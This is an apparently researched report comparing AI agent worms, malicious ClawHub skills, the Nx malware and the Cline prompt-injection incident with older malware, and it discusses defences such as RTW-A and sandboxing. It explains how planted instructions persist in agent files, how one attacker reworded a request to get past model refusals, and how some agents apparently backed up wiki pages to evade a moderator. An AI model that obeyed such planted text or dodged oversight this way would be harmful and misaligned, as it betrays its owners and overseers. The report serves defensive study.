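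The program found 31 carriers in the three frameworks, and 26 of them fed the user prompt. Models obeyed planted text more often there than in the system prompt. Zha and Wang suggest this is because models learn to treat user prompts as direct commands and give more weight to text near the end of their context. They rate obedience only as "high" or "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

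### Three agents in a row

In each framework, a single message from an account without special permissions infected a chain of three agents. A fourth chain, also of three agents, crossed from one framework to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. In further tests, an infected agent with few permissions got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's instructions, and another infected agent sent out its own instructions and workspace files.

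Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, obeyed 100% of the time. But these are small, old models, and Zha and Wang don't say how many trials they ran. They also warn that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if agents check in often, but they publish no measured times. OpenClaw agents check in every 30 minutes by default, so each step could take up to half an hour.

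A worm can also fail because agents summarise and rephrase what they pass on, which may remove the instruction to copy the worm. Zha and Wang used one model to write attack texts, another to summarise them and a third to judge whether the instructions had survived. They report that this made the instructions more likely to survive, but again give no figures.

Researchers first demonstrated worms of this kind in 2024. IT Brew's *AI worms demonstrate 'new kind of cyberattack'* (2024) describes Morris II, which Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton named after a computer worm from 1988. It attacked email assistants running ChatGPT, Gemini Pro and LLaVA. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, the assistant stored a poisoned email in its database, retrieved it when drafting a reply and copied the malicious text into that reply. In tests, the worm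 stole credit card details and social security numbers. Later that year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed malicious instructions passing directly between models working together. Zha and Wang point out that these attacks were built by hand for particular applications and did not persist across sessions as theirs does. Agents can now edit files that the software loads again, run commands and post messages on a timer, which gives a worm more ways to survive and spread. Some newer models, however, recognise a worm and refuse to help it.

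### What raises or lowers the infection rate

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the worm in AGENTS.md, ran its payload after a restart and then included the worm in an answer to an ordinary message. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. An earlier version of the study, *ClawWorm*, reports 64.5% because it covered only four of the five models.

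The worm travelled by three routes, and in separate tests the researchers followed each for up to five steps.

| Route | Success rate | Average number of steps, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious skill that the infected agent recommends | 82% | 4.8 |
| A web page that the infected agent links to | 51% | 4.1 |
| The text of a message | 55% | 3.0 |

Agents that install a skill or open a web page all get the same file, so the copies stay exact. When a worm spreads through messages, each model rewords it, and it weakened as it spread. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. Relying on a shared file has a disadvantage for the attacker, though, because whoever runs the marketplace or website can stop new infections by removing it. Agents that are already infected would still need cleaning.

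*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could persuade each other to adopt and pass on a goal or an action. The researchers paired agents with OpenClaw-style files, let them talk and then wiped their context. They had a model repeatedly revise the messages and kept the versions that spread best. Some goals spread through chains of up to 10 steps, though many changed along the way. One message about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor.

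The worms that carried an action spread more reliably, because they told each agent to copy the text word for word. Their payloads ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. The researchers also tried to evolve a worm that leaked secrets, but it failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had only some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Agents that saved the worm in SOUL.md, which the software loads automatically, infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it in another file did so only 17% of the time, mostly because they overlooked the instruction to spread it. This supports Zha and Wang's emphasis on the moment when stored text re-enters the context.

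The results are also evidence against Zha and Wang's suggestion that the weakness lies mainly in the agent's design, not its model. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. It removed the worm from its own SOUL.md and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so choosing a more capable model isn't a dependable defence.

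The agents' situation mattered too. Agents with programming work to do often forgot to pass the worm on, and agents told that they were on a social network were more suspicious. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook but couldn't produce a worm that spread there through posts alone. They had moderate success only after adding a script that overwrote the victim's SOUL.md, so the worm no longer had to persuade the model to save the text.

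Warnings worked much better in one study than in the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short paragraph about ideas that spread themselves made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the worm. Zhang and colleagues tested general advice and then stricter rules, the strictest of which forbade changes to the agent's own files at a stranger's request. The attack's success rate fell only from 65% to 37%. Malicious skills may explain part of the difference, since the warnings worked worst against them, but worms sent as messages still succeeded 35% of the time. The studies also used different models, and AgentWorm disguised its instructions as routine set-up steps, which a warning about self-spreading ideas might not have stopped either.

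### When an outbreak grows

Whether a worm dies out depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected agent reaches 20 uninfected agents and 4% of them become infected. The average is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new cases, so each round of infections is smaller than the last. If 8% become infected, the average is 1.6 and the outbreak grows. The threshold is always one new case per infected agent, which in this example means an infection rate of 5%.

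A small change in the infection rate can therefore greatly change the size of an outbreak. Starting from 100 infected agents, the tenth round would bring about 11 new cases at 4% and nearly 11,000 at 8%, if enough agents were left to infect. At 4%, the outbreak would add about 400 cases in total to the original 100 before it ended.

These are averages, and chance matters when only a few agents are infected. At 8%, an outbreak that starts with one agent would still die out about a third of the time if each contact succeeded or failed independently. But copies of the same model don't behave independently, so real outbreaks would probably be less predictable.

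Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as the number of other agents each infected agent meets. If the chance of infecting another agent is p, the worm tends to spread once that number exceeds 1/p. Meeting two agents would be enough with the worm in SOUL.md, but it would take six with the worm in another file.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how fast their worm would spread by assuming that each infected agent meets five others per round. For MiniMax-M2.5, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per infected agent each round, and they project that such a worm would infect most of a network of 40,000 agents within seven or eight rounds. But they did not measure the contact rate, and the 84% success rate comes from tests in which the infected agent had up to three attempts at each victim, with up to eight turns of conversation per attempt. The tests also had no people in the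 channel who might have noticed the attack. The researchers expect real worms to spread more slowly.

A defence can stop an outbreak without protecting every agent. In the invented example, if 40% of the agents had a defence that always worked, the average would fall from 1.6 to 0.96, which is below the threshold. A weak defence may not be enough when the infection rate is high. With five contacts, the strictest warnings in the AgentWorm tests would still leave an average of 1.85.

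### Restricting text that comes back

Switching off an agent's tools can interrupt the loop, but often only part of it. When Zha and Wang disabled messaging in one framework, the agent kept the worm but couldn't pass it on. With only file writing disabled, it passed the worm on but didn't keep it. Disabling both tools stopped the worm, but also most of the agent's useful work.

The proposed defence, RTW-A, leaves these tools in place and restricts what can happen after an agent reads untrusted text. The model doesn't have to recognise an attack, because software outside it labels text from strangers as untrusted, as well as anything the agent writes after reading such text. The rules depend on the kind of text.

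| Text | Rule | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Core instruction files | Only a trusted update from outside the agent can change them | The agent can't revise its own rules |
| Ordinary working files | The agent can't load an untrusted file while it has risky powers | The agent must give up those powers or have another program check the file |
| Notes for a current task | Permission to write them expires, and they can't set up later tool use | The agent can't plan its own future actions there |
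| Long-term memory | New notes stay in a separate store until software approves them | Only short, structured entries load automatically |
| Emails, web pages and messages from other agents | The agent may read them but then loses its risky powers | Sending a message or running a command may need approval |

The risky powers include sending messages, running commands and changing stored instructions. An agent gets them back only after a fresh start or a check by something other than the model.

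Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence W ≺ R ≺ A under these rules. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and action, that labels survive restarts, that the original files are clean and that the model can't remove a label. Given these assumptions, the result follows almost directly from the rules. The assumptions are hard to satisfy on a real machine, where an agent with a command line may be able to read or copy a file without the labelling software detecting it.

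RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three frameworks and published no figures for how much it slows an agent down. They say it doesn't disrupt legitimate work, but under the last rule in the table, an assistant that reads a stranger's email would need approval before it could reply. An owner who has to approve dozens of replies a day may start approving them without looking, which could let a worm through.

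OpenClaw already has a simpler option, a sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a temporary container. Any change to AGENTS.md disappears when the session ends, including the agent's legitimate edits. Zhang and colleagues' worm never succeeded with the sandbox on. Restricting only the commands an agent could run stopped the payload but hardly affected the spread, because the agent could still edit its files and post messages. None of the 50 live or backed-up configurations that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but this suggests that owners rarely turn the sandbox on themselves.

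### No confirmed outbreak outside the laboratory

No public report appears to confirm that a worm has spread from agent to agent outside a laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for one in real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts, but no sign that any had spread very successfully. They could have missed small outbreaks, because public posts don't show what an agent has saved in its files.

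In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, Lemmer-Webber (March 2026) pointed to a compromised software package called cline as the first real hint of such a worm. The package installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. All the victims got OpenClaw from that same package, so this wasn't yet a worm, as she acknowledges.

OpenAI's agents came closer in one respect during training that summer. They exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis, whose pages, like a persistent carrier, stored text that other agents read later. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agents backed up pages after noticing that a moderator was deleting them. But they were apparently sharing answers to help each other finish their tasks in time, and Willison doesn't describe any message that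 hijacked its readers and made them copy it.

Some "AI worms" in the press attack computers whether or not the victim has an agent. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one that uses a language model to plan each break-in (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). In 15 runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). It ran its model on infected machines with suitable graphics processors, so no model provider could have cut off its access.

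Anthropic studied a related threat, a worm that carries its own model. In Anthropic's test, a very large model called GLM-5.2 spread through all eight machines of a simulated network in four out of five trials. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 was too big to copy itself to those machines. It ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on each of them, and none of the other models tested could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help.

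## Comparison with conventional malware and supply-chain compromise

Defenders have long experience with logic bombs, worms and supply-chain compromises, which all predate AI agents. How much that experience helps against agent attacks depends on which parts of those attacks are new. This section compares them with four older cases.

### Four attacks without agents

Students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem discovered the Jerusalem virus in October 1987. It attached itself to program files under DOS, then the usual PC operating system. Once a user ran an infected program, the virus stayed in memory and infected nearly every other program the user ran. On any Friday the 13th after 1987, it deleted each program the user tried to start. The first such date was 13 May 1988, so the virus had about seven months to spread before it began deleting programs.

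The Code Red worm appeared in July 2001 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had released a patch for a month earlier. Six days after the worm's release, it had infected 359,000 machines. Each month, it spread from the 1st to the 19th, flooded certain internet addresses, including the White House's, with traffic from the 20th to the 27th, and then went dormant.

In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, intruders got into the system the company used to build Orion, its network-management software, and added a backdoor. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the altered software and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers received. The backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators, who then broke further into the systems of a much smaller group of customers. The White House counted nine federal agencies and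 about 100 companies in that group. The security company FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own offices.

Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a compression library found in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, two official releases contained hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins on his test machine took half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

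Conventional malware and supply-chain compromises already mixed categories of attack. Jerusalem was both a virus and a logic bomb, Code Red was a worm whose actions depended on the date, and the xz backdoor stayed inactive until someone used the right key.

### Eight points of comparison

| | Jerusalem | Code Red | SolarWinds and xz | Agent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A user runs an infected program | A flaw in a web server | An official release | Text the agent reads, a skill or a hostile model service |
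| What carries the payload | Machine code in program files | Machine code in a web request | Compiled code in trusted software | Plain language, code or both |
| Reliability | Same result each time, apart from bugs | Works on unrepaired servers | Works on systems that match its checks | Varies with the model, the wording and the run |
| Persistence | Infected programs | None after a restart | Installed software | Instruction files, memory, skills and settings |
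| Spread | Copies itself into other programs | Tries addresses across the internet | Normal distribution, without copying itself | Shared sources; from agent to agent in laboratories |
| Authority | The whole computer | Full control of the server | Administrator rights and wide network access | Whatever the owner gave the agent |
| Detection | Larger files and a slower computer | Odd requests in server logs | Investigation of a break-in; slow logins | Changed files, tool-call logs and unexpected connections |
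| Cleaning | Restore clean programs | Restart and repair the server | Remove the release, rebuild exposed systems and replace credentials | The same, plus restoring everything the agent reads |

Code Red exploited a programming error that installing Microsoft's patch permanently fixed. Prompt injection has no such patch, because an agent has to read instructions to be useful. Malicious skills are more like the SolarWinds and xz compromises, in which victims installed software from a source they had reason to trust.

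Code can also be unreliable. Sunday, a later variant of Jerusalem, never ran its payload because of a programming mistake. But its author could have found the mistake by testing, and the corrected version would have worked on every machine of the same kind. An attacker who plants a sentence can't be sure it will work on every agent of the same kind, even after successful tests.

Attacks on agents are harder to detect by looking for changed files. A copy of SolarWinds' Orion software should match what the company's programmers wrote, so any unexplained difference is suspicious. The places where an attack on an agent can persist, such as its memory and instruction files, are supposed to change, and the agent often makes the changes itself. But anyone who opens the file can read a planted sentence, while specialists needed days to work out what the malicious code in xz did.

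Two of the older attacks were also noticed because they used too much computing power. Jerusalem slowed some PCs to a fifth of their normal speed after half an hour, and the xz backdoor delayed Freund's logins. An extra sentence in an instruction file causes no comparable slowdown.

None of the agent attacks has spread nearly as far as the Code Red worm did. Code Red needed only a vulnerable server, and it sent its attack without checking whether a machine ran Microsoft's software. An agent worm has to get each victim's model to follow its instructions, and nobody has confirmed an outbreak outside a laboratory.

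What an attacker can do depends on how much access the compromised software has. Under DOS, every program could do anything on the computer, and Orion was a valuable target because it had access to whole networks. A personal agent may have access to its owner's email, files, bank account and source code. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told The Stack that no earlier consumer software had concentrated credentials to this extent.

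### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, resembles older software repositories such as npm, and attackers quickly began to target it in the same way. According to Unit 42's summary of the first reports from February 2026, the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed, and another, Koi Security, documented 341 malicious skills. The survey that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380 suggests a far lower rate. The difference probably comes from when each team looked, which skills it chose and what it counted as malicious.

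Many of these skills contained ordinary malware. Some included instructions for the agent to install a supposedly required program that in fact stole passwords from Macs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that one fake trading skill reached ClawHub's front page.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) examines five skills, and at least three of them use techniques that would work without a language model. One contained more than 460 lines of working code for checking betting odds, along with a hidden function that gave the attacker a live command line on the victim's machine. The function ran even if the agent only opened the skill's help page. A weather skill displayed the forecast and then tried to add the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in. Another weather skill sent an outside address the file where users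 often keep their credentials.

The other two skills relied on the agent's normal behavior. The first, wake-up, told agents to recruit other agents, kept a record of its "infections" and had the agent check back every four hours. VirusTotal thinks it may be an art project and doesn't say how many agents it recruited. The second, devinism, wrote reminders into SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, so the agent could keep following the skill after its owner deleted it. Its author presented it as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread. The same method could plant a logic bomb that remains after the skill is deleted.

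In January 2026, O'Reilly published a test skill called "What Would Elon Do" on the marketplace, then named ClawdHub, to show how easily an attacker could get people to install a malicious skill. According to 404 Media, it was advertised as helping people make decisions like Elon Musk, but displayed a harmless message telling them that they had been hacked. O'Reilly used a simple flaw to raise its download count above 4,000, which made it the most popular skill on the site. The Stack reports that developers in seven countries then downloaded it.

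O'Reilly's experiment shows that a stranger could put code on other people's agents within days, without breaking into anything those people owned. The false count did not measure the number of victims. Faking popularity is an old trick that sellers also use with online reviews. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes another flaw that let attackers manipulate the rankings.

Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub failed to block between February and May, after it had added automatic scanning. One, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files that large. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that omnicogg had more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks, but download counts on the marketplace have been manipulated before, so that figure is unreliable.

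Two of the five skills are harder to compare with older malware. One, called money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. Before each answer, it had the agent download a list of about 60 products and recommend them through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, as the attacker in the Agents of Chaos study could change Ash's constitution. The other skill, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared wallet before the launch of a new token. Its operator could buy first at the lowest price, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

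Commission fraud and schemes to inflate prices are old, although Unit 42 calls both techniques novel. Using an agent lets attackers exploit the user's trust in their own assistant. A user who would ignore an advertisement may follow the same link when the assistant recommends it.

### The Nx packages that used the victims' own AI tools

Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, is downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions after stealing a publishing token through a badly configured GitHub workflow. StepSecurity found that these versions stayed online for just over five hours.

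The Nx malware collected credentials from each machine and posted them to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, as the Nx maintainers' advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) confirms. It also looked for the AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool in a mode that doesn't ask for permission and told it to search for files worth stealing. The tampered Trivy extension used the same approach half a year later.

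Because the stolen files were public for a time, Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* could measure how well each part of the attack worked. The leak exposed the credentials of more than 1,700 users and contained over 2,000 verified secrets. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts.

The AI tools contributed little to this. About half the victims had one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many of the remaining searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. Overall, the AI step produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases. It yielded over 20,000 files, but they contained fewer than 100 valid secrets.

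An earlier report, Wiz's *s1ngularity*, describes the AI step as succeeding in "hundreds of cases". This is consistent with the later analysis, which found files from 225 users in a sample of more than a thousand. But "hundreds" makes the AI step sound like a powerful new method of attack, although a few lines of prewritten code did most of the damage.

Unlike most components that ordinary malware encounters, AI tools can refuse a request because of its purpose. The attacker rewrote the request to the AI tools twice. One version claimed that the search was an authorised security test, and Wiz links that wording to more refusals.

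The Nx malware also contained something close to a conventional logic bomb, which didn't need a language model to interpret it. The malware added a shutdown command to the file that runs whenever a user opens a new terminal window. The added command was the implant, opening a terminal was the trigger and the shutdown was the payload.

### How a GitHub issue led to a tampered version of Cline

Cline is an AI coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new issue (a bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow copied its title straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could also run commands.

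In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how this could lead to a false release. A title could contain an instruction to install a package that would run the attacker's code. Claude obeyed every time in Khan's own test copy of the project, though he doesn't say how many tests he ran. The instruction looked like a routine set-up step, which may be why it worked when hackerbot-claw's demand to vandalise a page did not.

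That code would have had few permissions of its own. But GitHub caches files that workflows reuse, and the issue sorter shared its cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could replace the genuine cached files with altered ones. When the nightly job used them, it would run the attacker's code and expose the tokens for publishing Cline, which also worked for normal releases.

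Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several times to reach Cline. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the workflow within half an hour. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) admits that staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

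Michael Bargury recovered a deleted GitHub issue showing that an attack took place well before the publication. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces the attack to an account named glthub-actions, which opened the issue on 28 January with wording taken from a test repository that Khan had left public. Bargury believes the account belonged to someone who looks for security flaws to earn rewards, partly because it had also tested a New Relic repository that invited such attempts.

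The link between that account and the release is less certain. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but couldn't establish whether they got in through the issue sorter. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer told him they had working tokens. These traces fit one attacker, but none shows who published the false version.

Bargury's title describes the incident as one agent compromising another to install a third. The first step fits that description, because a hijacked Claude would have given the attacker a route to Cline. The later steps needed only ordinary code and a stolen token, and a person could have done them all. The payload users received was harmless, as Rizwan says, because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but whoever held the token could have sent them anything.

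### Old failures or a new kind of attack

Those who see little new in these incidents point to their causes. VirusTotal describes the malicious skills as "old ideas" in a new package. Khan and Rizwan both concede that no individual part of the Cline attack was new. Rizwan compares giving a language model a command line while it reads strangers' text to giving every GitHub user that command line. On this view, the owner's mistake was giving too many people too much access, and any program in the same position would have been dangerous.

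Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* compares three examples of malware that calls an AI model: Nx, the tampered Amazon Q extension and LameHug. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, prompted a model on Hugging Face for commands to collect documents. Wiz argues that these attackers could have written the commands in advance and tested them. Calling a model instead made the malware fail more often and probably left a record with the AI provider. Wiz suspects the attackers did it mostly for the novelty.

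That verdict was fair for those cases, but Wiz also expected attackers to move on to software that adapts to each victim. By 2026, Guan and colleagues had built a worm that planned a separate break-in for each machine, and Google had found an agent that worked out flaws from security updates. A malware author who doesn't know the target can't write the commands for such attacks in advance. This adaptability is a real change, though so far it has helped attackers at least as much against ordinary computers as against agents.

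The argument that the payload itself is new is based on its use of natural language. O'Reilly argues that a cautious user could once read a program before running it, but a skill's effect depends on how a model interprets it. "You can't audit runtime behaviour by reading static files," he told The Stack. Unit 42 argues that skills differ from npm packages because their instructions can steer the agent into using its own authority, without any technical exploit.

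O'Reilly overstates how easily people could find earlier attacks by reading code. Anyone could read the xz library, but the backdoor was found because of a slow login. Reviewers can also spot many malicious skills by reading them, since they don't need to predict a model's behaviour to see that a weather skill shouldn't install a login key. His argument is stronger for a skill like money-radar, because a reviewer can see from its file that it downloads a list, but not what next week's list will contain or how the agent will present it.

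Unit 42's point about authority also has a precedent in DOS, which gave every program control of the whole computer. Later operating systems restricted what each program could do. An agent that shares all its powers with every skill repeats the DOS design, and its developers could restrict each skill in the same way.

Earlier attacks also blurred the line between documents and programs. VirusTotal mentions macro malware, small programs hidden in office documents. Users could turn macros off and still read the document, but an agent can't do its work without responding to language. This is the best reason for treating plain-language payloads as a new kind of payload. It limits what defenders can expect from the model, but they can still use much older methods to control the software around it.

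HiddenLayer's *Why Autonomous AI Is the Next Great Attack Surface* (2026) falls between the two positions. It says skill marketplaces are repeating the history of npm, but notes that existing security controls were not made for software that chooses its own actions. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, which covers Nx, suggests a similar middle position. In it, the researcher Paul McCarty describes the use of victims' AI tools as an evolution of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine.

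### Defences that carry over and defences that weaken

Least privilege, the practice of giving each program only the access it needs, is the conventional defence that carries over best to AI agents because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Khan recommended that Cline's issue sorter lose the ability to run commands or edit files. If the company had set it up that way from the start, the injected title couldn't have made the sorter run commands. This restriction interferes little with an agent that sorts messages, but more with one that has to build and test software.

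A software signature proves who published the software but doesn't prove that it is safe. SolarWinds, for example, signed updates that attackers had tampered with. Cline now attaches a record to each release that links it to the source code and the workflow that built it. Version 2.3.0 would have lacked such a record, because someone published it directly with a stolen token. But an attacker who altered the build through the cache might have received a valid record, so Cline also stopped using cached files in its publishing workflows.

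Reviewing instruction files works if the owner treats them as code. VirusTotal recommends treating SOUL.md and AGENTS.md as carefully as login keys, by making them read-only by default and checking every change. It also advises owners to pin the version of each skill they use and compare updates with that version before accepting them. Neither measure helps with instructions that a skill fetches from a server each time it runs, unless the owner blocks the connection.

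VirusTotal suggests blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. This would have stopped the weather skill from sending credentials to an unfamiliar address. It wouldn't have stopped the Nx malware on a developer's machine, because that malware sent its data to GitHub, which developers need to access. Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's connections with its documentation. This catches undisclosed connections, but it wouldn't have caught money-radar, which named its server in its instructions.

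Replacing credentials remains essential, but the incidents show that people often do it badly. More than 24 hours after GitHub removed the repositories from the Nx attack, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. Wiz found that only about 5% still worked after GitHub revoked them in bulk. Cline relied on a management page that showed no active tokens while the exposed one was still valid. It now tests the old credential to confirm that it no longer works. Tokens that expire within minutes or hours reduce the need to replace credentials after a leak, and Cline has stopped using permanent ones for npm.

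Signature scanning, which searches files for known malicious patterns, is the conventional defence that loses the most effectiveness against attacks written in plain language. It has always been poor at detecting variants. Scanners that recognised the Jerusalem virus needed new patterns in 1990 for Westwood, a variant with similar effects but different code. Plain-language attacks are much easier to vary, since anyone can reword a sentence and a model can do so thousands of times.

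However, some failures on ClawHub happened simply because the scanners missed a known pattern. In May 2026, Unit 42 found two skills for traders that used the same fake requirement as more than 300 earlier skills. ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A better signature might have caught them.

A clean test run on an isolated machine is also weaker evidence that an agent is safe than it is for an ordinary program. Wiz points out that testers see the AI step of malware such as Nx only if the test machine has a working AI tool, and that the tool may produce different commands each time. The Amazon Q attacker also tried to keep the code from running in test environments.

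Permission prompts were a weak defense before agents existed. O'Reilly compares them to the warnings in Windows Vista, which people learned to dismiss without reading. A hijacked agent can also add a convincing explanation to each request for permission.

Cleaning up a compromised agent takes more work than removing a bad package. Some early ClawHub skills created scheduled tasks that kept contacting the attacker after the owner had deleted the skill, and devinism left its lines in the agent's instruction files. O'Reilly says no established procedure exists for investigating a compromised agent. Most of the steps Matsuoka recommends for cleaning one are ordinary. The extra step is deciding which of the agent's notes to keep, because months of useful memory may contain one sentence that an attacker wrote.
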